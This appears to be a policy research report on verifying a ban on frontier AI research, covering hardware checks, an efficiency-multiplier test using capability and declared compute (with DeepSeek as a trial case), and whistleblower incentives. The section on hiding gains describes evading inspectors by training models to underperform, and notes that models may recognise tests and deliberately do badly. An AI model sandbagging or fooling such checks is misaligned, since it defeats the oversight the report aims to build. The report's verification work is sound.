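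On these assumptions, inspectors could find an experiment hundreds of times smaller than the error in Dean and Larsen's accounting. But the assumptions are demanding, because the taps have to capture all the traffic and repeating honest work has to give the same answer nearly every time. If one in 1,000 checks of honest work failed because of a hardware fault or a rounding difference, the 37,500 checks would produce about 37 false alarms and perhaps three real ones. The method also catches only false records. If the owner recorded the experiment's computation accurately but described it as work on medical software, the repeated calculation would match, and someone would have to notice the forbidden method in the code.

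Taps could also stop a company from using the chips that serve its customers to help with secret training. Reinforcement learning needs a model to make huge numbers of attempts at tasks, and a company might try to smuggle those attempts out among ordinary replies to customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests recomputing enough of the output to cut the capacity for such smuggling below 0.01 per cent. The paper's guess is that governments might need about a year to put this and similar measures in place. Developers would need at least another year to devise training methods that worked around them, unless AI was rapidly speeding up research. These measures are meant to slow large training runs, but a small experiment would have far fewer attempts to smuggle.

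To make such checks possible, Baker and colleagues called in July 2025 for engineers to design or identify suitable taps and sensors, make tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and build small clusters that both sides could guard. They also wanted tests for code written to fool inspectors who repeat only part of a calculation. The strongest kind of tap would need new hardware next to the chips. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) described a small group of engineers working on technology for checking a slowdown. If governments agreed to a ban before that technology was ready, inspectors would have to rely mainly on the companies' own logs.

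## Can hidden efficiency gains be read from a model's capability and declared compute?

Inspectors who don't trust a company's logs could test its finished models instead. A developer that has secretly found better methods will probably have a model more capable than expected from its declared compute. Scher includes this test among his checks on declared organisations, but ranks it eleventh out of twelve. He thinks it would be most useful where inspectors can see little of the development, perhaps because governments wouldn't agree to anything more intrusive.

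### The efficiency multiplier

To turn the idea into a number, inspectors would take four steps:

1. Collect models trained with approved methods at several sizes, and fit a curve showing how capability rises with compute.
2. Test the suspect model to measure its capability.
3. Use the curve to find how much compute approved methods would need to match it, C_ref.
4. Divide C_ref by the compute that the developer declared, C_d.

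The result, M = C_ref / C_d, is the efficiency multiplier. If everyone uses approved methods and declares compute honestly, M should stay near 1. Suppose a developer declares 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, and according to the curve, approved methods would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP to produce an equally capable model. Then M is 6. If methods improve threefold a year, the whole field would take about 1.6 years (ln 6 / ln 3) to make that much progress.

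The curve needs a scale for capability. Raw test scores are unsuitable because some tests are much harder than others and no score can exceed 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduced 1,324 known scores. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

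They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. When better methods raise b, a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share the same data and methods. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 points of capability.

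With this formula, an inspector can calculate M from how far the model's measured capability lies above the curve at its declared compute. If that gap is g, then M = e^(g/k). A gap of 0.3 points gives an M of about 6.

Because k is small, a small error in measured capability causes a large error in M. An error of 0.1 points changes M by a factor of 1.8. The ten best models in the 2025 data were within about 0.2 points of each other, so the gap between first and tenth place corresponds to a threefold difference in compute. Chance alone could cause an error of about 0.1 points. If a model gets about half the answers right on a 500-question benchmark, its score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. On a benchmark where scores rise slowly with capability (a slope of 1 in the formula that Ho and colleagues used), that error changes M by a factor of 1.7. Inspectors could reduce the error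 by using more questions and benchmarks whose scores rise faster with capability.

### How often inspectors would catch a year's progress

Since honest developers won't all have an M of exactly 1, inspectors would need a threshold above which they investigate. The right threshold depends on how uncertain the baseline curve and the measurements that go with it are. Nobody has measured the errors in honest developers' M under a ban, so the calculation below assumes they are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of either a factor of 2 or a factor of 3.

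If inspectors accept false alarms for 5 per cent of honest developers and the error factor is 2, they would investigate any developer with a measured M above about 3.1. If efficiency triples each year, a developer hiding a year's progress has a true M of 3, so its measured M would exceed that threshold about half the time. With an error factor of 3, the threshold rises to about 6.1, and inspectors would catch the same developer only about a quarter of the time.

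| Hidden progress at 3 times a year | True M | Chance of an alarm, error factor 2 | Chance of an alarm, error factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 year | 3 | 48% | 26% |
| 2 years | 9 | 94% | 64% |
| 3 years | 27 | over 99% | 91% |

The result for the developer with an M of 6 depends heavily on these assumptions. With an error factor of 2, only about one honest developer in 200 would get an M that high. With an error factor of 3, about one in 20 would, and an M of 6 would fall just short of the threshold.

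Inspectors could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but they would miss more violations. With an error factor of 2 and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, they would detect a year's hidden progress only 23 per cent of the time.

The years in the table are years of progress by the whole field. A small hidden team would probably be slower, so it might need several calendar years to make one year's worth of that progress.

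Comparing a developer with its own past would remove some of the error. If the curve is wrong, or the developer's engineers are unusually good at tuning approved methods, M will be off by a similar amount every year. Suppose the remaining error in each measurement is only a factor of 1.5. Comparing M before and after a year of hidden progress would then raise an alarm about 60 per cent of the time. However, honest engineers also get better with practice, so M would probably drift upwards a little without any cheating.

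Inspectors could also look for a rise in capability across all developers. Ho and colleagues tested a program designed to look for sudden acceleration at the frontier. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in an average of 38 per cent of simulations where nothing had changed, and they recommend it only for flagging cases that need a closer look. During a freeze the trend should be flat, so a rise might be easier to recognise than a change in an existing upward trend.

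### How uncertain the baseline is

Estimates of past progress show how hard this kind of measurement is. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to predict text to a given standard halved about every eight months. It left out gains from post-training, which estimates from 2025 partly captured. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that includes post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly other developers can match an existing capability with less compute.

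| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training | about 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pre-training, without distilled models | about 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | all training | about 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | catching up, including post-training and distillation | 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the averaging | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

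Some estimates agree better than these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. But agreement on an average is a poor guide to the likely error for a single model. The 2024 paper warns that its method can't give reliable results over short periods or for particular innovations, and an inspector would need reliable results for both.

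The averages are also in doubt. The 2024 estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's newsletter, a writer who worked on the 2024 paper calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The writer describes the evidence as shoddy overall, but still thinks an improvement of several times a year is likely because different approaches point that way.

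MIRI's figures vary even more. For each level of capability, its study tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach that level and measured how fast that amount fell. The yearly improvement ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, depending on the level. In the comments on the study's full text, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that some of the reference models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The study's author reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold instead of 60-fold, while the other figure stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that these models hadn't driven the result, but still thought the wide spread made the method unreliable.

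An inspector can notice that M is 6 without knowing the rate of progress, but needs the rate to interpret it. An M of 6 represents 1.6 years of progress at 3-fold a year, but only about five months at 60-fold. Faster progress would also make cheating easier to catch. At 10-fold a year, a year of hidden work would raise an alarm 95 per cent of the time if the error factor is 2, and 67 per cent if it is 3.

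Differences between developers are a more serious problem for M. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4, performed about as well as Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute. An inspector who used Grok 4 as the reference would give GPT-5 an M of about 5. Under a ban, developers would have to use the same list of methods, which should narrow such gaps, but differences in data and skill would remain.

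The slope of the curve is uncertain too. The three Llama families gave k values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. A model 0.3 points above the curve would have an M of 4.5 if k were 0.20, but 12 if k were 0.12. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the lowest value, which came from Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The choice of reference methods can change the answer. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments compared the Transformer with older networks, calculated the efficiency advantage of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. It grew by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stayed at twofold relative to ordinary (dense) Transformers. An inspector using an outdated reference could therefore conclude that a company had made rapid hidden progress when it had only trained bigger models.

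Approved techniques also interact. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements cut compute 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a 21.7-fold saving. An inspector who predicted C_ref by multiplying the separate gains would have been wrong by a factor of nearly three.

A treaty body could do better than historians of AI, because it would know which methods were allowed and could train its own reference models with them. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about 23 days at half their peak speed. The body could train models at several sizes up to the ceiling and measure the slope directly. But if a developer's model at the ceiling had an M of 6, matching it with approved methods would take six times the compute that anyone could legally use. Inspectors would then have to extrapolate beyond their own data or compare the model with ones trained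 before the ban.

### Other explanations for a high multiplier

Inspectors can't tell from M why a model is better than expected. A developer that secretly used 6 × 10^24 FLOP with approved methods would have the same M as one that used 10^24 FLOP with a method six times as efficient. Both would have broken MIRI's draft rules, but inspectors would need to look for different evidence in each case. To test for undeclared compute, they could check the developer's chip records and rerun parts of the declared training.

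Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce an even higher M. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities while using about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original. Counting only the smaller model's compute would give an M of about 30, equivalent to more than three years' progress at threefold a year. The developer would have used a well-known technique and benefited from the teacher's compute.

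Inspectors could search the training data for text written by other models, and ask AI companies whether the developer had made unusually large numbers of requests to their models. They could also compare the model with the best teachers available to the developer. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond the most capable models. If the suspect model were clearly better than any known teacher, distillation alone probably wouldn't explain it, though the developer might have had access to a stolen or secret model.

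Better training data is perhaps the hardest explanation to separate from better algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for much of what people have called algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and examples written by other models, and the largest companies spend billions of dollars on data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its new dataset, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency.

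To tell whether a model's unusual capability came from better data or a hidden method, inspectors could train one model with the approved code on the developer's data, and another with the developer's code on standard data. If only the first did unusually well, the data would be the likely cause. The test would take the least compute with small models, but some gains appear only at larger sizes, so finding no gain from the developer's code in small models wouldn't rule out a hidden method. Whether the better data broke the rules would depend on what the agreement said about data.

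Extra post-training can also raise capability a lot for little compute. In Epoch AI's list of estimates, individual post-training methods give gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. The estimate for early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, is about 10 times on some science and mathematics tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on one index with reasoning and 41 without it. To check how much of M came from post-training, inspectors could ask for the model as it was at the end of pre-training, test both versions, and require compute figures for each stage.

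A model can also make up for less training by reasoning for longer. M doesn't include the extra compute used to run it, so inspectors would have to give every model the same amount of compute for each question.

A model's measured capability also depends on its prompts and tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of software vulnerabilities. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent on its first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. An inspector who tested a new model with the better set-up and older models with the worse one would wrongly attribute the resulting gain to better training. Testing every model with the same set-up, and retesting the reference models whenever the set-up improves,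 avoids this error.

A model may also score well because its developer trained it on the test questions or very similar ones. In the discussion of MIRI's study, the critic warned that later models are more likely to have been trained to do well on benchmarks, and that questions leak into training data over time. Inspectors could write new questions and keep them secret.

Several modest effects can together account for M. If distillation contributed a factor of 3 and better data a factor of 2, and the two effects multiply, they would explain all of an M of 6. To show that a forbidden algorithm was responsible, inspectors would have to measure each of the other effects or rule it out, and each measurement would have its own error.

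### How a developer could hide its gains

A developer could also make M look lower. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a test establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do. An M of 1 therefore doesn't show that a developer obeyed the rules, though an unexpectedly high score is evidence that needs explaining.

The developer could train its model to do slightly worse on the inspectors' tests. On the 2025 scale, hiding an M of 6 means lowering measured capability by 0.3 points. A model that could score 50 per cent would have to drop to 43 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to 29 on one with a slope of 3. Small, consistent drops would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models, so inspectors would benefit from including steeper benchmarks.

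The model might also underperform without its developer's help. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system could recognise a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly. Scher, writing two years later, says evaluators still lack techniques that work reliably on models increasingly aware of being tested. Neither source measures how much this would lower M.

Inspectors could train the model further on examples of the tested skill to try to bring out its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work where people can supply good examples, but not for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody could provide the examples. Most tests used to estimate M probably fall into the first group. The developer would have to hand over the model's parameters or let inspectors run the extra training on its premises, which would be much more intrusive than answering test questions.

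A developer could also hide an efficiency gain by declaring too much compute. If a secret method let it train a model with only 10^23 FLOP, it could declare 6 × 10^23 and keep its chips busy with a second training run it planned to discard. M would then be close to 1. This would waste five-sixths of the declared compute, but the developer could later use the better method outside the inspectors' view. Inspectors who reran parts of the declared training would have a good chance of catching the substitution.

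### DeepSeek as a trial run

The closest thing to a real test came in early 2025, when DeepSeek's models surprised people in the United States. DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek declared 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for V3's full training. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months before V3, performed about as well or worse, though it took 30.84 million hours on H100s, which are better chips.

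Suppose governments had frozen AI methods when Llama 3.1 came out and used it as the reference. Measured in chip-hours, V3 would have had an M of about 11, above the threshold for either error factor, so inspectors would have opened an investigation. Five months of progress at threefold a year would explain an M of only 1.6, and even MIRI's rate of 60-fold a year would explain only 5.5.

Outsiders offered much the same explanations that an inspector would have considered. Sanderson and colleagues note that some suspected DeepSeek of using more chips than it admitted. US export controls gave a company with banned chips a reason to keep quiet about them. For hidden computing to explain the whole difference, DeepSeek would have had to use about 28 million undeclared chip-hours, equivalent to running 19,500 extra chips for 60 days. DeepSeek reported that its figure covered only the official training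 run and left out earlier research and experiments. An honest developer and an inspector could therefore disagree about C_d because they were counting different things.

Others suspected distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it hadn't done so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included answers that OpenAI's models had written. Epoch AI finds it unsurprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, given how quickly methods improve, and even less surprising if DeepSeek distilled a lot.

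The third explanation was better methods, many of which DeepSeek had published. V3 used a mixture-of-experts design, multi-head latent attention and low-precision arithmetic. Sanderson and colleagues estimate, based on Google's earlier Switch Transformer, that mixture-of-experts designs train about seven times as efficiently as dense ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about twofold.

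Llama 3.1-405B was a dense model, although mixture-of-experts designs were already well known. A reference that included these designs would have lowered V3's M from 11 to about 1.6 using the first estimate, or 5.5 using the second. An M of 1.6 wouldn't have raised an alarm at all, and 5.5 would have done so only with an error factor of 2. Much of the apparent discovery may therefore have come from comparing V3 with a model that didn't use the best known methods.

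Outsiders never had the access they needed to determine how much each explanation contributed. They could download V3's parameters and read a detailed description of its methods, but they couldn't inspect the chip records or the training data. Inspectors would need both to check for hidden compute and distillation.

The dispute returned in February 2026, when Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for training their own models. Anthropic found the accounts in its own records, so an AI company may be better placed than an inspector to notice distillation. But it would have no such records if the developer distilled from an open model on its own chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be much further behind without American models and methods, which suggests that an M calculated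 for a Chinese model could include a lot of progress made by American developers.

### What inspectors could do with the result

Because so many things can raise M, a high value would justify only further investigation. An agreement could set out the steps in advance. If M went above about 3, for example, the developer might have to explain the result and provide its training records. If it went above 10, or stayed high after inspectors had tested for distillation and better data, the other side could ask for a short-notice inspection. MIRI's draft limits the number of short-notice inspections, so ranking developers by M would help governments decide where to use them.

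The first stage would still find some violations. A company that had secretly made two years' worth of progress, and released the resulting model for anyone to test, would probably be flagged. It would then have to invent an explanation that matched its chip records, code and data. To avoid this, a company would have to keep its best models private or make them perform worse, and either would reduce what it could earn from cheating.

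Private models are the main gap. Scher says inspectors need access to any model they want to evaluate, so the test can't work if development is entirely secret. An agreement could require developers to submit every model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP before using it, even inside the company. That would cover declared runs on monitored chips, but not a project in a secret data centre, where inspectors would have no declared compute and no model to test.

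## Would insiders report violations?

Insiders know about a hidden project even when inspectors have nothing to test. A better training method may exist only in a few files and a few people's heads, so a team member may be the only one who can reveal it. Insiders can also explain what an experiment was for, which inspectors couldn't learn from the code or power readings.

Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and think governments could set up both within a year. Until technical checks were ready, inspectors would depend heavily on people coming forward.

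### What a potential reporter weighs

An engineer on a covert team of 50 might report the project because she thinks the work is dangerous, wants a reward, or fears prison if a colleague reports first. But she could lose her job and her friends, and she may have broken the law herself by joining. If the state runs the project, reporting it could also endanger her parents or children.

She may not even be sure that the work is forbidden. A manager could ask her to make training more stable without mentioning that the same change would halve the compute. With a list of approved methods, she could check whether a technique was on it instead of judging whether the improvement was significant. Scher also proposes teaching researchers the rules, the penalties and the ways to report, which would cost little. An office that answered anonymous questions would let people check whether work was forbidden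 before they accused anyone.

Corporate fraud cases give some idea of what insiders risk by reporting violations. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases where an employee came forward by name, the employee claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

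### What AI company insiders have done so far

The best-known case in AI is that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

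In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will have noticed.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about superhuman systems. He said AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The following week, Republican senator Blackburn quoted him in an opinion piece calling for new laws, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026).

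In October, two researchers who had left Google DeepMind in London over Google's military work drew attention to a clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that one of them, Andreas Kirsch, had challenged the clause in September through a formal protected disclosure, without result. Google has since told staff that it won't enforce the clause against people who leave, and has dropped the post-employment part for new hires, but it has not changed existing contracts. British law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

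These cases show that some AI researchers will give up money and good jobs for their convictions. They are weaker evidence that insiders would report violations of a research ban, because none of these people revealed a secret project. They objected to risks, products and contracts that their managers already knew about, and most had left or were leaving. They could also count on support from journalists and the public. Someone who reported a covert project they worked on would be admitting to a crime themselves.

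### What the law protects in late 2026

A ban would remove one obstacle described in the 2024 letter, because the forbidden research would be illegal and ordinary whistleblower laws would cover reports of it. Whistleblower protection specific to AI is currently patchy.

In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation, but it offers no rewards for reporting. It would cover reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to deal with a specific danger to the public. If Congress enacted a research ban, reports of violations should be covered. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections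 For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks and requires the biggest companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group it protects. The protection now covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer who discovered a banned experiment might have to rely on the state's general law for people who report crimes.

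New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

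People who work on government secrets are the most likely to know about a state project, but they have less protection. The two main American statutes protecting whistleblowers who work for contractors don't apply to the intelligence agencies, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*. An executive order of 20 November also tells contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their government work. The order leaves the whistleblower statutes in place, but employees may not want to prompt such a notice. In August, a watchdog found that the National Security Agency's non-disclosure agreements omit the required language on whistleblowers' rights (Wagner 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*).

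All these laws also assume that the person reports to their own country's authorities. That works when the violator is a company or a rogue academic. If the government runs the project, its own offices are the wrong place to report, and telling a rival government could count as espionage. A research ban would need each country to legalize reports to the international body, even when they contain state secrets.

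### Paying for reports

Scher proposes copying the whistleblower program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects because of their information, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. People can report anonymously, and the law protects them from retaliation.

Research on other American schemes suggests that rewards encourage insiders to report. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees can often use the law. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. The two groups of companies differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole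 gap.

A later study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), provides stronger evidence of cause and effect by using court rulings that made the False Claims Act more or less generous to whistleblowers. After favourable rulings, people filed more lawsuits, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra reports were no worse on average. In 2014, however, British financial regulators had reported finding no empirical evidence that rewards raised the number or quality of disclosures.

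The SEC model would need changes to suit a research ban. The SEC pays informants out of fines, but a secret state project or three academics with a rented cluster may never pay a fine. Fixed sums would solve this, and the US State Department already offers them for information about terrorists. The sums would have to be large, since Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake in an ordinary job and a covert project could pay its staff more. They should also be higher for early reports, because a percentage of the final fine gives a reporter some reason to wait while the violation grows, which would be dangerous here.

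The SEC also won't pay people whom a court has convicted over the same violation. In a covert team, nearly everyone with useful knowledge would be guilty, so a ban would need an amnesty. Competition authorities already offer one to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that discoveries of American cartels rose when the government strengthened this policy in 1993 and later fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with fewer cartels forming. The offer works partly by making members distrust each other. Our engineer might prefer to say nothing, but she would know that any of her 49 colleagues could confess first and leave her with the prison sentence.

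The nearest American proposal to reward reports in AI concerns chips. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Congress is now considering other chip controls for its year-end defence bill, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) doesn't list this proposal among the source bills. The usefulness of a tip also depends on the office that receives it, and the roundup describes a case that illustrates this limit. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that they suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

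### How likely a leak is

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the team. If each of N members has a chance p of reporting in any year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one has reported after t years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

If each member has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a 50-person project has a 39 per cent chance of exposure in its first year and 78 per cent within three. A 10-person project has a 10 per cent chance in the first year and 26 per cent within three. For the smaller project to have a 50 per cent chance of exposure within three years, each member's yearly chance of reporting it would have to be about 2.3 per cent.

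Nobody knows the right value of p, and 1 per cent may be far too high. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (David Robert Grimes, *PLOS ONE*, 2016) estimated it from three American secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The FBI case gave the highest rate, about 0.0245 per cent per person per year. The other two gave about 0.0004 per cent.

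| Yearly chance that each member reports | 10 people, 1 year | 10 people, 3 years | 50 people, 1 year | 50 people, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 10% | 26% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.0245% (FBI forensics) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.0004% (surveillance) | 0.004% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.06% |

Critics have found flaws in Grimes's leak rates that bias them in opposite directions. He used only secrets that came out, which probably makes leaks look too common. But for the surveillance programme he counted the agency's whole staff of about 30,000, though far fewer knew about it, which makes leaks look too rare. Also, none of the three secrets came with a reward, an amnesty or an offer of asylum for leakers. It is reasonable to hope that a ban offering all of these would have a higher rate, but the rate would have to be about 40 times that of the FBI case to reach 1 per cent.

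Assuming that members decide independently also overstates the chance of detection. Project leaders would choose loyal people, and some would choose better than others. Suppose that in half of all projects each member has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting per year, and in the other half 1.9 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of exposing a 50-person project within three years falls from 78 to about 54 per cent. Most of the missed projects would be the disciplined ones, which are probably also the most capable.

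The value of p also determines how much a lack of reports should reduce a government's suspicion. Suppose again that a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden project, this time with 50 people. If p is 1 per cent, three years without a report reduce that chance to about 5 per cent. At the FBI rate, they reduce it only to 19.4 per cent. A government that wanted to rely on insiders would therefore need some evidence that they would report violations.

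Automation would also leave fewer people who could report. Even if each person had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the project each year, a five-person project would have only a 14 per cent chance of being exposed within three years.

### Reporting on a secretive state

Mordechai Vanunu is a clear example of an insider who was punished for exposing a secret weapons programme. He worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985 and secretly took photographs there. In October 1986, after nuclear experts had examined his pictures, *The Sunday Times* in London published his account and concluded that Israel had far more warheads than outsiders believed. By then a woman working for Israeli intelligence had persuaded him to fly to Rome, where agents drugged him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than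 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government forbade him to leave the country or speak freely to foreigners.

By his account, about 150 people could enter the underground building where the plant separated plutonium, and it had been running for about 20 years. One public disclosure in roughly 3,000 person-years is a rate of 0.03 per cent a year, close to the FBI figure. One case can't establish a rate, and Israel has a freer press and easier foreign travel than many states that might cheat. But the similarity is a reason to doubt that a rate of 1 per cent would hold in a well-guarded programme.

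Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet and then Russian chemical weapons programme, took a similar risk in 1992. He revealed in a Moscow newspaper that the programme had developed a new class of nerve agents while Russia was negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons. The authorities jailed him and charged him with disclosing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994 after protests at home and abroad. He later moved to the United States. Western governments also got much of their information about the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors.

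Vanunu and Mirzayanov had advantages that an AI researcher might lack. Vanunu's photographs showed equipment that experts could recognise, while photographs of a covert AI project would show an office, some servers and a screen of code. Both men also spoke in places where newspapers would print what they said. In a more tightly controlled state, their disclosures might never have reached anyone who could use them.

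An agreement could make reporting less risky for insiders. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because a person who can escape alone may still refuse to leave a spouse or child behind. A government could defeat the offer by barring the relatives of researchers who do sensitive work from leaving the country. Treaty members could forbid such restrictions and treat them as a warning sign.

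Scher and Thiergart want reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. Encryption can hide the content of a message, but in a country that monitors its networks, visiting the inspectors' website could be enough to identify the sender. Safer channels would look like ordinary activity, such as a hidden form inside a popular app or a conversation at a scientific conference abroad. Sudden wealth would also give a reporter away, so a fund abroad would have to hold any payment until the person could leave.

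### Asking people directly

Interviews put less of a burden on insiders, who only have to answer questions. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under a research ban, inspectors would ask leading researchers whether they had done forbidden work since the ban began, what they had worked on and who else was involved. If inspectors spoke privately to 200 people for an hour each, their government couldn't easily tell which of them had reported a violation.

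Who else is present at an interview matters a lot to whether a researcher will speak openly. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview, to protect them from misconduct by foreign officials. That would reassure researchers if their country is honest, but silence them if it isn't. Scher and Thiergart prefer neutral locations and guarantees of safety, which fits the purpose of the interview better.

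Insiders may be reluctant to talk even when inspectors have a strong right to interview them, as happened in Iraq. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, or abroad with their families. By early March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, most of them in the preceding week. Some governments took the reluctance as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it turned out to have no stockpiles. The scientists had reason to fear their government whether or not they had anything to report, so the inspectors could learn little from a refusal.

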